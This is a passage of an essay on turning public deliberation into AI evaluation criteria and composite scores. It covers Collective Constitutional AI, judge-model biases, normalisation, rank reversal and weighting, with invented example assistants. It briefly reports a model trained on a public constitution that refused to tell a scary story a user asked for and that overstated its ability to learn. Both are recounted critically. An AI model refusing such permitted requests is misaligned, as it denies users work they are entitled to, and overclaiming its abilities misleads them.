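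The threshold removed unpopular statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", and also divisive ones. Two of the divisive statements, both from the researchers' own starting list, contradicted each other. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving both out didn't settle which should come first, and the trained model still has to act when the two priorities conflict. The remaining principles can conflict too. One is to choose the most creative response, and another is to choose the response that sticks most closely to facts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

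### How merging sets weights

The researchers then merged similar statements, with three people working independently and settling differences by consensus. For example, they combined "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and two similar statements into one principle. They also split a statement that the AI should both be objective and send users to other sources. The final list had 75 principles.

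Merging statements into principles affects how much each subject counts. If every principle gets the same weight, a subject with three principles has three times the influence of a subject with one. The public list had six statements about avoiding harm, one of them from the researchers' starting list, and six about benefiting people. The researchers merged the harm statements into three principles and the benefit statements into two, so avoiding harm got 50% more weight, although nobody had decided that it was more important.

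Merging can also change which system wins. Suppose the residents of the invented city had made three overlapping recommendations about crisis help, covering suicidal people, violence at home and homelessness, and each assistant's score on all three matched its current score for crisis handling. If the editors merge the three, C still wins, with 85.0 to B's 84.3. If they keep them separate and average all five criteria, the same test results make B the winner with 89.8, while A and C tie at 83.0.

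Anthropic merged duplicates partly because Polis shows each person only some of the statements, so people may unknowingly repeat an idea that someone else has already submitted. The number of repetitions is therefore weak evidence of how much people care. But Anthropic also concedes that keeping duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that it is not sure it made the right trade-off. This choice is easier for a minipublic, because its members can merge ideas themselves, as the Swiss assembly did when it reduced its eight clusters of concerns to five.

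The choice of test cases also affects how much each principle counts. Anthropic used the same prompts to train on the public constitution as on its own, and now thinks this was probably a mistake, because some public principles may not be relevant to any of the prompts. A principle about people with disabilities has little effect if hardly any prompt involves disability. The balance of the training data also mattered. Early versions of the models answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful previous responses, because the data rewarded harmlessness much more than helpfulness. The team reduced the weight of the harmlessness data until the models behaved sensibly. That adjustment, in which the public had no say, probably changed the models more than many of the principles did.

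### What rewriting can lose

Participants mostly wrote that the AI should or should not do something. Constitutional AI needs instructions for choosing between two responses, so the researchers reworded every statement by hand. They tried to change as little as possible, but the comparison format changed the meaning. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* gives the final wording, and Huang and colleagues published many of the original statements.

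| Original statement | Principle used in training | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The AI should never sexually harass users" | Choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" | A ban became a comparison, and conduct became users' perception of it |
| "AI should never control humans" (merged with two others) | Choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" | A ban became a comparison |
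| "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity" | Choose the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence" in its validity | A condition became a matter of degree |
| "AI should not show others how to harm themselves" | "Do NOT choose responses that show users how to harm themselves" | The ban survived |

When a ban is rewritten as a comparison, one option wins even if all of them violate the ban. For example, a grader comparing two responses that both contain unfounded claims still chooses one, and training makes responses like it more likely. A buyer can have the same problem. If the invented city rewrites its limit as "choose the assistant least likely to fail people in crisis", it will still choose B. But if B's maker withdraws, the city will choose A, which fails 10 in every 100 people in crisis, twice the assembly's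 limit. Under the original wording, it would reject both A and C.

The last row of the table shows that the format allowed bans, but only two of the 75 principles contain one. Anthropic also considered quoting each public statement unchanged and asking for the response "most consistent with" it, which would have kept every "never" and "unless". The team decided against this because the result would have differed in style from the constitution it knew worked.

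The words "unless" and "when" determine which cases the testers count. The invented recourse indicator measures how often an assistant explains how to reach a human reviewer when it should. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test conversations involve a decision the resident can challenge, and C gives the explanation in 170 of those 200 and in none of the others. C scores 85 per cent. If the editors drop "when it should", the testers count all 1,000 conversations, so C's score falls to 17 per cent, while an assistant that adds the notice to every message, including those about swimming pool opening hours, scores 100 per cent.

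Testers can better judge what a vague demand is for when the assembly gives its reason. If the assembly wanted people to know about the reviewer because residents had been missing appeal deadlines, an answer that names the office but not the deadline should fail, though it would probably pass if testers didn't know the reason.

The Anthropic experiment contains a similar case. One public principle is to prefer the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". People presumably wanted an AI that really improves, but a grader who sees only text can reward only the appearance of learning. When the researchers asked the trained model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and said it was designed to learn continuously. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution answered that its knowledge was fixed by its training, which was more accurate. Another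 public principle is to prefer the response that is "least scary", and the model trained on it refused to tell a scary story to a user who had asked for one, which I doubt many voters intended.

Some principles are too vague to test. The public constitution asks for the response with "the most good qualities", the "most worthwhile" one and the "most acceptable" one, and two testers could easily disagree about any of these. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* suggests that agreement across groups may depend more on offering concrete solutions than on leaving room for several interpretations. If so, precise statements need not lose support, and it is better to ask participants for them before the vote than to add details afterwards that nobody has agreed to.

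### What the trained model did

Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on the public constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, so differences in behaviour should come from the principles.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
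| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The clearest difference was in social bias. The public model showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a standard test, especially disability, which the public constitution emphasises more. Its answers to political questions were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

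The harmlessness result is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant in one place but describe the models as equivalent in others. Their table also labels the row "harmfulness". If a higher score means more harmless, people preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. The gap of 22 Elo points is small, and means the higher-rated model would win about 53 per cent of comparisons.

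None of these tests measured whether the model followed the public's principles, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so its lower bias isn't evidence that it does what the participants asked. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

The participants also never discussed the statements with each other. In *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, sarin and Bao argue that mathematical rules for combining opinions are not neutral and cannot produce alignment if people had no chance to deliberate. Huang and colleagues agree that deliberation could have produced a more considered public voice.

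### Keeping the record

The project's greatest strength is its openness. The team published the votes, the code, both constitutions and examples of what it merged and dropped, so outsiders can see that the two contradictory statements came from the researchers and that "never" became "least likely".

A useful record has an entry for every criterion, with the original passage, the level of support in each group, any dissent, the statements merged into it and the reason for each change of wording. For the invented limit on crisis failures, the entry would keep the assembly's words "must not" and "one in twenty". It would also list questions that the text leaves open, such as what counts as directing someone to help, so that the editors can ask the assembly's members before testing begins.

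## Putting different measurements on one scale

Once the editors have written the criteria, testers turn each answer into a number and then convert the numbers for different criteria to a common scale. In the invented example, the second step alone can move assistant C from first place to last without changing any test results.

### From an answer to a number

The simplest way to grade an answer is an exact check, a small program that tests the text for a definite feature. Weval offers many exact checks, including whether an answer contains a certain phrase or stays within a word limit. An exact check always gives the same text the same grade, but it misses any wording its author did not expect. An assistant that tells a resident "you can ask a member of staff to look at this again" has explained recourse, but a check for the words "human reviewer" gives it zero. Some checks give partial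 credit, so an answer with two of three required terms gets 0.67.

Human raters and judge models can recognise an idea in different words, and grading answers against most of an assembly's requests requires one or the other. Judge models are much cheaper when there are thousands of answers to grade.

An answer's score also depends on how its grades are combined. Weval's test authors can list some points as required and offer alternatives for others, and the documentation describes two ways of combining the grades. In one passage, the best alternative counts as one more point alongside the required ones. In the step-by-step formula, the required points together make up half the score and the best alternative the other half. In the documentation's example, the required points are graded 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the best alternative is graded 0.1. The formula gives 0.425, while the other rule would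 give 0.59.

### What five grades assume

Weval's judge models normally give a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose these stand for "not met", "slightly met", "half met", "mostly met" and "fully met". Few people would dispute the order of these grades, but averaging them also treats the steps between them as equally large, so that going from "not met" to "slightly met" counts as much as going from "mostly met" to "fully met".

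For example, one assistant gives two people in crisis a telephone number without encouraging either to call, and the judge model grades both answers "half met". Another assistant helps one person fully and ignores the other. Both assistants average 0.5. If the assembly thinks a bare telephone number is worth only 0.2, the first assistant's average drops to 0.2 and the second's stays at 0.5. The test results don't show which value is right. Weval has an experimental scale with finer steps, which reduces rounding but makes the same assumption about the spacing between grades.

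An average grade also doesn't show how often an assistant fails. An assistant that fully meets the crisis criterion in 95 of 100 conversations and fails in 5 averages 0.95, and so does one that fully meets it in 80 and mostly meets it in 20. The assembly's limit of one failure in twenty applies to the number of failures, so the testers have to decide which grades count as failing before they can apply it.

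### How far to trust a judge model

The Collective Intelligence Project tested about a dozen judge models in 2025. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that their grades depended on several things that should make no difference. When the models chose the better of two responses, they picked the second about 61 per cent of the time. In one format, telling them to avoid position bias strengthened this preference by more than 5 percentage points.

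Grading one response at a time means there is no first or second response to choose between, but the order of the criteria still affected the scores. Clarity scores were about 3.5 per cent lower when clarity was the last criterion. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when grading clarity alone, but 4 when grading it together with other criteria.

If the same drop of 3.5 per cent affected crisis handling in the invented city, B's 98 would become 94.6, just below the 95 the assembly requires, and the city would have no assistant it could use. The order of the three would stay the same, because A and C would also lose 3.5 per cent. A bias that affects every system equally does little harm to a ranking, but it can change whether a system meets a fixed minimum.

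The format of the scale had the largest effect. When judge models rated how sexist a text was from 1 to 5, the average was 1.68, but it rose to 3.17 when they rated the same text with letters from A to E, where A meant most sexist. The difference is more than a third of the scale. Padolsey suggests that models have learned from sources like star ratings that high numbers are good, and so are less likely to give high numbers for bad qualities. If so, testers should word their criteria so that a higher grade is always better.

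Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, but judge models still have position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found it in two judge models already in production use, though it found only a very small preference for longer answers, another common worry. The two models' test-retest reliability, which measures how closely a repeated test reproduces the first result, was above 0.95. Getting the same grades from a judge model twice is therefore weak evidence that the grades are right. Adding a second judge model, as Weval does, helps only if the two have different biases.

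A more basic problem is that the judge model may not apply the criteria at all. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge model's written criteria explain its overall verdict. They argue that poorly designed benchmarks that rely on judge models can produce rankings that look very certain but are mostly noise. This would be especially damaging for a score based on public deliberation, because the public's criteria would appear in the instructions without determining the result. Grading each criterion separately and adding up the grades removes the overall verdict, but something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, can still affect each grade.

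To check a judge model's grades, people can grade a sample of the same answers and compare the results. Mushkani (2026), in *Benchmarks for Vision–Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, argues that anyone who reports how well a model agrees with people should also report how well those people agree with each other. If two residents agree on only 60 per cent of answers, a judge model that agrees with one of them on 60 per cent is doing about as well as the other resident.

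### When people disagree about the criterion

People agree very little on some criteria. In *Street Review*, a project in Montréal, residents judged photographs of streets rather than AI answers, but the researchers had the same task of turning words like "inclusive" into numbers. They interviewed 28 residents and condensed their descriptions of good and bad streets into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity (Mushkani and Koseki, 2025).

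*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports two tests of agreement. In one, 17 people ranked seven images from best to worst on each of twelve criteria. For "inclusive" and "practical", the intraclass correlation was near zero or negative. This statistic is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and around 0 when rankings agree no more than random ones would. In the other, 12 people in three groups rated 20 streets on four criteria from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), first alone and then together after a discussion. Agreement was higher than in the ranking test, and discussion raised it on all four criteria, though people still agreed more about aesthetics than about inclusivity.

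It is unclear which test is more accurate. In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) think that ratings hide conflicts that rankings expose. But rankings also force people to separate streets they consider equally good, which can create disagreement. The tests also used different numbers of images, and with 12 and 17 participants, neither result is very precise.

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that discussion sometimes led people to interpret a criterion differently or notice other features of the street. The joint ratings therefore measure something slightly different from the individual ones, and higher agreement after discussion is not simply a gain in accuracy. On Vivian Avenue, six demographic groups gave average inclusivity ratings between 1.7 and 3.0, with a mean of 2.07. The joint rating was 2.6, higher than the ratings of five of the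 six groups. The joint rating is the better figure if the discussion corrected factual mistakes, such as overlooking a ramp, but the mean may be better if one persuasive person dominated.

Wheelchair users rated another street 1 for accessibility, while some LGBTQIA2+ participants rated it 4. As with the Oxford vote on AI tools for carers, an average would not reflect either group's rating.

Testers also have to decide how to count answers from people who see no difference. In a related project, residents compared images from an AI image generator before and after the researchers had trained it on local preferences. In 2,100 comparisons, they preferred the trained version 700 times and the original 300 times, and chose "neutral" 1,100 times. The trained version's success rate can correctly be reported as 33 per cent of all comparisons, 70 per cent if the neutral choices are left out, or 60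 per cent if each neutral choice counts as half a win. Mushkani regards the neutral choices as a finding in themselves, because they suggest that many of the comparisons had no clear answer.

If an assembly asks for an assistant that "treats everyone with respect" but its members cannot agree on which sample answers do so, averaging more ratings won't solve the problem. The organisers should ask the members for a narrower definition, or leave the criterion out of the score and report the disagreement.

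### Four formulas

The invented assistants' results are all percentages, so they can be averaged without normalisation, which gives 78.3, 84.3 and 85.0. But the assistants differ by only 10 points on accuracy and by 35 on recourse, and a point may not be worth the same on each. If the city also measured response time in seconds, it would have to convert the results to a common scale before averaging them. The OECD handbook covers several ways to do this, of which the most common are min-max scaling, z-scores and distance to a reference. Ranks are the simplest alternative.

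In these formulas, x is a system's result on one indicator:

min-max: I = (x − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)

z-score: I = (x − mean) / standard deviation

rank: I = the system's position, where 1 is best

fixed goalposts: I = (x − lower goalpost) / (upper goalpost − lower goalpost)

The first three depend on which systems are compared. Fixed goalposts, which the Human Development Index also uses, are values chosen in advance. Testers reverse the direction of any indicator where lower is better, such as response time, before averaging.

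| Method | What it keeps | What it discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Min-max | How large the gaps between systems are, relative to each other | How good the results are: the lowest gets 0 even if it is excellent |
| Z-score | The same relative gaps, and how far each system is from the average | How good the average is |
| Rank | The order | The size of every gap |
| Fixed goalposts | Relative gaps, and how good the results are by an outside standard | Differences beyond the goalposts, if scores stop at 0 and 1 |

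The next table applies them to the invented assistants with equal weights, using goalposts of 0 and 100.

| Assistant (invented) | Min-max | Z-score | Average rank | Goalposts 0 and 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.519 | 0.012 | 2 | 0.783 |
| B | 0.524 | 0.023 | 2 | 0.843 |
| C | 0.500 | −0.035 | 2 | 0.850 |

The last column is the plain average divided by 100, so the city was already using fixed goalposts. With min-max or z-scores, B comes first and C drops to last.

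Ranks produce a three-way tie, because each assistant comes first on one criterion, second on another and third on the remaining one. Comparing the assistants in pairs doesn't produce a winner either, because B beats A on two of the three criteria, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judge models' preferences between pairs of responses can be circular in the same way. Many rankings compare every model with a single baseline, so circular preferences can make the order depend on which baseline is chosen.

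C falls under min-max because of the trade-off rates the formula sets, meaning how much of one indicator makes up for losing one unit of another. Min-max stretches the 10 points between the best and worst accuracy across the whole scale from 0 to 1, and does the same with the 18 points on crisis handling. One point of accuracy therefore counts as much as 1.8 points of crisis handling, so five more correct answers in every hundred make up for failing nine more people in every hundred in crisis. The assembly never stated this trade-off, and the rate depends entirely on which three products happened to be available. The city would be using it while believing it had weighted the criteria equally.

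### How a weak fourth assistant changes the winner

Suppose a fourth assistant, D, enters the comparison with 70 for accuracy, 55 for recourse and 60 for crisis handling. It is worse than B and C on everything, but adding it changes the min-max scores to 0.775 for C, 0.724 for B, 0.596 for A and 0.048 for D. C is first again, although the results for A, B and C have not changed. A change in the order of two systems caused by adding or removing a third is called a rank reversal.

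D causes the reversal by stretching some scales and not others. The range for accuracy grows from 10 to 25 points and the range for crisis handling from 18 to 38, but the range for recourse stays at 35 because A's 50 is still the lowest result. Adding D therefore reduces the weight of one point of crisis handling from 1.94 points of recourse to 0.92. B's main advantage over C loses more than half its value, while C's advantage on recourse is unchanged.

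Z-scores produce the same reversal, with C at 0.618, B at 0.497 and A at 0.179. With ranks, B and C still tie, but A falls behind them because D beats it on recourse. Only the scores with fixed goalposts stay the same.

The city wants to know whether B or C would serve its residents better, and the existence of a bad product like D has no bearing on that. D does show that accuracy on the market goes as low as 70, which makes the difference between 85 and 95 look less important, and this would be relevant if the score were meant to show how products compare with the market. But a score that depends on which products are entered would also be easy to abuse, since C's maker could win the contract by entering a deliberately poor product under another name.

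### A scale anchored on two AI models

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many benchmarks, has a scale based on two named models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the calculation estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so that they fit the results as well as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

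A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point. The estimates have no natural unit, so Epoch AI stretches and shifts them until Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. If c is a model's capability before this adjustment, this amounts to:

index = 130 + 20 × (c − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (c of GPT-5 − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

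This has the same form as the formula for fixed goalposts. One point on the index is a twentieth of the distance between the two models, and newer models can score above 150. Adding a very weak model cannot change the bottom of the scale, as adding D did. Rank reversals are still possible in principle, because the calculation uses all the results together and a new model's results can change the estimated difficulties and slopes.

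Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 but could equally well have chosen 30 and 50, so GPT-5's 15 per cent higher score does not mean it is 15 per cent more capable. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and the margins for all other models describe their position relative to these two. The same rise on the index also corresponds to different gains on different benchmarks. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, but from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

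This kind of scale is suited to measuring relative progress. A city could anchor its own score to the assistant it uses now and a well-known competitor, but the score would show only how a product compares with those two, not whether it is acceptable. The index also describes each model's capability with a single number, which makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The invented assistants don't follow this pattern, since A is the best at accuracy and the worst at recourse.

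### Who should set the goalposts

Setting goalposts means deciding which result is bad enough to score zero and which is so good that further improvement doesn't matter. Both are largely judgements about what people need, so an assembly can make them if someone explains what the numbers mean in practice.

Suppose the invented assembly sets goalposts of 80 and 100 for accuracy, 50 and 100 for recourse, and 95 and 100 for crisis handling, where 95 is its existing limit. Results below a lower goalpost count as 0. B then scores 0.417, C 0.400 and A 0.250. One point of crisis handling above 95 is now worth 4 points of accuracy, which is probably closer to what the members intended.

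This result is fragile. If the members decide that 95 per cent accuracy is enough and lower that goalpost from 100 to 95, C overtakes B by 0.456 to 0.444. They might well not realise that this change makes accuracy more important. Organisers should therefore show members the trade-offs that their goalposts imply, using examples such as "one more person in crisis gets help, but four more questions get a wrong answer", and let them revise the goalposts if the trade-offs look wrong. This should happen before anyone sees the test results, because afterwards people would know which system each change favours.

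C nearly wins even with a score of 0 on crisis handling, so a lower goalpost does not exclude an unacceptable assistant. The city still has to apply the limit separately to do that.

Experts have to supply some of the numbers. For example, if the goalpost is the Australian jury's standard for medical AI, they have to supply the accuracy of current practice. An assembly that meets once and then dissolves cannot keep such a goalpost up to date.

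Mushkani proposes a standing body for this purpose. It would maintain a public "value register" of the criteria that residents agree on well enough to set benchmarks for and those they still dispute. The body could also recommend that the city pause or revise a system, while a council committee would authorise any wider use. Mushkani suggests that accessibility is suitable for benchmark targets but inclusivity should remain a matter for discussion.

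A standing body would cost more than a single assembly, and its members might gradually come to think more like officials than like residents. Calling some of the original members back every year or two would be cheaper. Either way, scores from before and after a change of goalposts aren't comparable, so the city should recalculate the old results with the new goalposts and publish both versions. Otherwise, residents can't tell whether a higher score means that the assistant improved or that the standard dropped.

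## Setting the weights

Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2018) distinguish two meanings of "weight" in *On the Methodological Framework of Composite Indices*. A weight can be how important people say a criterion is compared with the others, or it can be the trade-off rate that a formula applies, such as how many extra correct answers make up for one more person in crisis who gets no help. A weighted sum needs trade-off rates, but assemblies usually provide judgments of importance.

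### Importance is not a trade-off rate

Suppose the invented assembly has 100 members, and each divides 100 points among the three criteria. On average they give 30 to accuracy, 20 to recourse and 50 to crisis handling. Applying these weights to the test results in per cent gives B a score of 88.5, C 84.0 and A 83.5.

In a weighted sum, the trade-off rate between two indicators is the ratio of their weights. Here crisis handling has a weight of 50 and accuracy has a weight of 30, so if crisis handling falls by one point, accuracy has to rise by 1.67 points to keep the score the same. The members said that crisis handling matters most, but that doesn't determine the rate, and they never agreed to this one.

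As with equal weights, normalising the results changes how many points of accuracy a point of crisis handling is worth. With the same weights of 30, 20 and 50, the min-max formula makes it worth only 0.93 points, and A overtakes C for second place. With the assembly's goalposts (80 to 100 for accuracy and 95 to 100 for crisis handling), it is worth 6.67 points. In all three versions, the city could truthfully announce that crisis handling has half the weight.

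Car buyers make the same distinction. Most would say that safety is more important than comfort, but would choose the more comfortable of two cars if the other were only slightly safer. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, complain that practitioners know weights don't measure importance but still ask for them as if they did.

One remedy is to ask about specific amounts of improvement. The IMF (2021) recommends weighting an index of national well-being by relative marginal utilities, which compare the extra satisfaction people would get from a little more of each thing. An assembly can do something similar by dividing its points among specific improvements, such as "accuracy rises from 80 to 100" and "crisis handling rises from 95 to 100". The answers fit the formula as long as the city uses the same end points as its goalposts.

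### Ways to get weights

Equal weights are the most common choice. According to Greco and colleagues, index builders defend them as simple and objective, or use them because they lack a theory, lack data or can't agree. The claim of objectivity is weak, because treating an essential criterion and a minor one alike is also a judgement. Tofallis (2012), in *An automatic-democratic approach to weight setting for the new human development index*, calls equal weights the "agnostic" option. They suit an index builder who doesn't know what the public wants, but a city that has convened an assembly can ask its members how much each criterion matters.

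Equal weights also depend on how the builder groups the indicators. Italy's statistics office sorts 134 indicators of well-being into 12 groups of different sizes, so giving each group the same weight gives individual indicators different weights. Merging duplicate recommendations has the same effect.

Dividing 100 points is quick and easy to explain, and it lets people show how strongly they feel. As a rule of thumb, Greco and colleagues recommend fewer than ten indicators, since people become inconsistent with more. The method was designed for panels of experts, but it would work as well with an assembly. Its main weakness is that people naturally divide the points by importance unless the organisers tell them which improvements they are comparing.

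In pairwise comparison, members consider two criteria at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. If a member says that crisis handling is twice as important as accuracy, and accuracy three times as important as recourse, the weights are 60, 30 and 10. Crisis handling should then be six times as important as recourse, so if the member says "three times" when comparing those two, the organisers know that the answers are inconsistent. This check is the method's main advantage. But the number of pairs grows from 3 with three criteria to 45 with ten, and the question is still about importance.

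The answers also depend on the method. Greco and colleagues describe a study in which 20 experts weighted the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index, a ranking of countries. The experts first divided points among the indicators, then compared the indicators in pairs. For most experts, the two sets of answers did not match. ODI, a development think tank, cites a similar problem in medicine. Researchers used several questionnaires to value the health of people with rheumatoid arthritis, and the highest estimate of the cost of an extra year of healthy life was more than double the lowest.

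Choices between whole profiles come closest to measuring trade-off rates. A member might choose between one assistant with 95 per cent accuracy and 90 per cent crisis handling, and another with 85 per cent accuracy and 96 per cent crisis handling, with recourse the same for both. Someone who picks the second values six points of crisis handling more than ten points of accuracy, so each point of crisis handling must be worth more than 1.67 points of accuracy to them. A statistical model can estimate the rates from many such choices. *Health system goals* (2013) used this method, known as a discrete choice experiment, to weight the aims of a health system, and *What are Valid Weights for the Human Development Index?* applied it in the United Kingdom.

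The method takes more of the members' time, and few of them could check the model's calculations. It also assumes that good results elsewhere can make up for any bad result. If a member would never accept an assistant that breaches the assembly's limit on crisis failures, no trade-off rate can describe that member's view. Still, an assembly that meets for several days probably has enough time, and the examples give members something concrete to discuss.

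Statistical methods derive the weights from the test results without asking anyone. One such method, principal component analysis, can find the combination of indicators on which systems differ most. Applied to the three invented assistants' percentages, it gives recourse a large positive weight and the other two indicators negative weights, so directing more people in crisis to help would lower an assistant's score. Three systems are far too few for a sensible analysis, but even with more data, differences between products wouldn't show what people value. Paruolo and colleagues note that the builders of an index of product market regulation dropped this method for a simpler and more transparent one.

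Finally, each user can set their own weights. The OECD created its Better Life Index in response to a commission on alternatives to gross domestic product (Carnegie UK, 2024). The index compares countries on topics such as housing, civic engagement and life satisfaction, and visitors to its website could decide how much each topic counted. This avoids imposing one set of values on everybody. It works well for people who are curious about where life is good, or for a buyer with unusual needs, but a city that must sign one contract still has to choose one set of weights. An official who can see how each change affects the ranking can also keep adjusting the weights until their preferred supplier wins.

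### Stated weights and actual influence

Even when everyone accepts the weights, an indicator can have much more or less influence on the ranking than its weight suggests. Paruolo and colleagues measure this influence with a statistic called the main effect:

main effect = variance of the average score at each value of the indicator / variance of all scores

Suppose we group countries by life expectancy and calculate the average index score at each level. If those averages vary almost as much as the countries' own scores, the main effect is close to 1, and a country's life expectancy is nearly enough to predict its score. If the averages are all the same, the main effect is 0. When the relationship is a straight line, the main effect equals the squared correlation between the indicator and the score.

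In one of their examples, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. All three indicators have the same spread, but people who score well on teaching also tend to score well on administration, with a correlation of 0.7, while publications are uncorrelated with either. The main effect is then 0.66 for teaching and for administration but only 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that publications have about a third of the influence of teaching, even though the two have equal weight.

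Researchers analysed the 142 countries with complete data and found a large discrepancy in the 2009 Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by health, education and income.

| Indicator | Stated weight | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 |
| GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 |

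Enrolment had a third of the weight of GDP per person but almost the same influence. The four indicators were closely correlated, so each ranked the countries in roughly the same order, and the paper calls the weights "little more than cosmetic". By contrast, in a 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students, which was meant to represent teaching, had 20 per cent of the weight but only 9 per cent of the total influence.

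Changing the weights often can't fix this. For five of their six indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each part its intended influence. In four of the five, at least one weight had to be negative, which would penalise countries or universities for doing well on something the index was supposed to reward.

However, a gap between weight and influence is not always a fault. If every assistant on the market directed 99 per cent of people in crisis to help, crisis handling would have no influence on the ranking, and the city would be right to choose on other grounds. The main effect also doesn't show whether a criterion's relationship with the score is positive or negative. With the assembly's average weights, accuracy has the highest squared correlation with the score, at 0.82, but the correlation is negative because the most accurate assistant comes last and the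 least accurate comes first. The measure is most useful for a ranking of dozens of systems, where the publisher can use it to avoid claiming that a criterion "determines half the result" just because it has half the weight.

### An average that describes nobody

The invented assembly's average weights were 30 points for accuracy, 20 for recourse and 50 for crisis handling, but its members were split. Sixty of them gave the three criteria 10, 10 and 80 points, and the other forty gave them 60, 35 and 5.

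| Weights (accuracy, recourse, crisis handling) | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 members: 10, 10, 80 | 86.5 | 93.9 | 81.5 | B |
| 40 members: 60, 35, 5 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 87.8 | C |
| Average: 30, 20, 50 | 83.5 | 88.5 | 84.0 | B |

No member gave crisis handling anything close to 50 points. Forty members' own weights put C first by more than 7 points, but the average puts B first by 4.5, which could be mistaken for a clear decision by the whole assembly.

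Using the average weights gives the same scores as calculating a separate score for every member and averaging those, so the result depends on the size of each camp's lead as well as its number of members. B leads by 12.4 points in the first camp and C leads by 7.35 in the second, so B would still win if the first camp had only 38 of the 100 members. People with extreme weights can therefore outvote a moderate majority, which gives anyone who understands this a reason to exaggerate. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers but would not help here, because for each criterion it equals the larger camp's weight, and the other forty members would have no effect.

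The city could publish both rankings instead. Readers would see that the assembly disagreed about B and C, but that both camps ranked B above A. An official who chose B would have to defend that choice openly to the forty members, without presenting it as the result of a calculation.

Publishing two rankings also has drawbacks. The makers of B and C could both advertise that the public ranked their product first. Real opinions also rarely divide so neatly, and someone has to decide where to divide the camps. That choice made Polis's results unstable in the French election data. With five or six camps, most readers would give up. A reasonable compromise is to publish the average together with the share of members whose own weights produce each winner, and to add the camps' full rankings when the split is as close as 60 to 40.

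Before publishing anything, the organisers should ask the members why they disagree. Forty people gave crisis handling only 5 points, which is odd because their assembly had just set a limit on crisis failures. They may have thought the limit already dealt with the problem, and divided their points by what matters when comparing assistants that pass it. The other sixty may have divided theirs by overall importance. If so, the two groups might hold the same values but have answered different questions, and the average would be meaningless. An hour of discussion could be enough to find out whether this happened.

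### The World Health Organization's ranking of health systems

In 2000 the World Health Organization (WHO) ranked the health systems of 191 countries on five indicators, using the same weights for every country. The weights came from a survey of about 1,000 people, roughly half of them WHO staff. The respondents knew a lot about health systems but were not a sample of the populations whose systems the WHO ranked.

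The WHO's weights can be compared with those from *Health system goals*, which asked people to make trade-offs. The last two rows are only roughly equivalent. The WHO measured "responsiveness", meaning how well a system meets people's expectations for things like dignity and prompt attention, while the later study measured the benefit people get from the process of care.

| Goal | WHO, 2000 | *Health system goals*, 2013 |
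| --- | --- | --- |
| Average level of health | 25% | 29% |
| Equal distribution of health | 25% | 34% |
| Fair financing | 25% | 24% |
| Responsiveness, or process of care | 12.5% | 7% |
| Equal distribution of the above | 12.5% | 6% |

The later study gave the last two goals about half the weight that the WHO did. This suggests that another reasonable survey could have produced quite different weights. It doesn't prove the WHO's weights wrong, because the difference could come from the method, the people or the definitions.

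McKee (2001), in *The World Health Report 2000*, summarised for a WHO consultation the dispute that followed. The health economist Alan Williams doubted that the same criteria could apply everywhere, because Europeans and Americans disagree about whether health care is a basic right. He also argued that overall values are irrelevant to policy-makers, who must decide whether a little more of one thing is worth a little less of another. Williams was right to distinguish importance from trade-off rates. A health minister who learns that fair financing has a quarter of the weight still doesn't know how much to spend on it.

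Other critics attacked the data. Almeida and colleagues pointed out that the WHO had no data on health inequality for 133 of the 191 countries, or on responsiveness for 161. These indicators had half the total weight, and at least 103 countries must have lacked data on both, so half of the score for most countries was based on estimates. Christopher Murray and several colleagues defended the ranking, replying that figures such as GDP also rely on estimates and that the WHO had at least printed its own in italics. The WHO italicized them in the tables for the separate indicators but not in the table of composite scores, the one most readers would look at.

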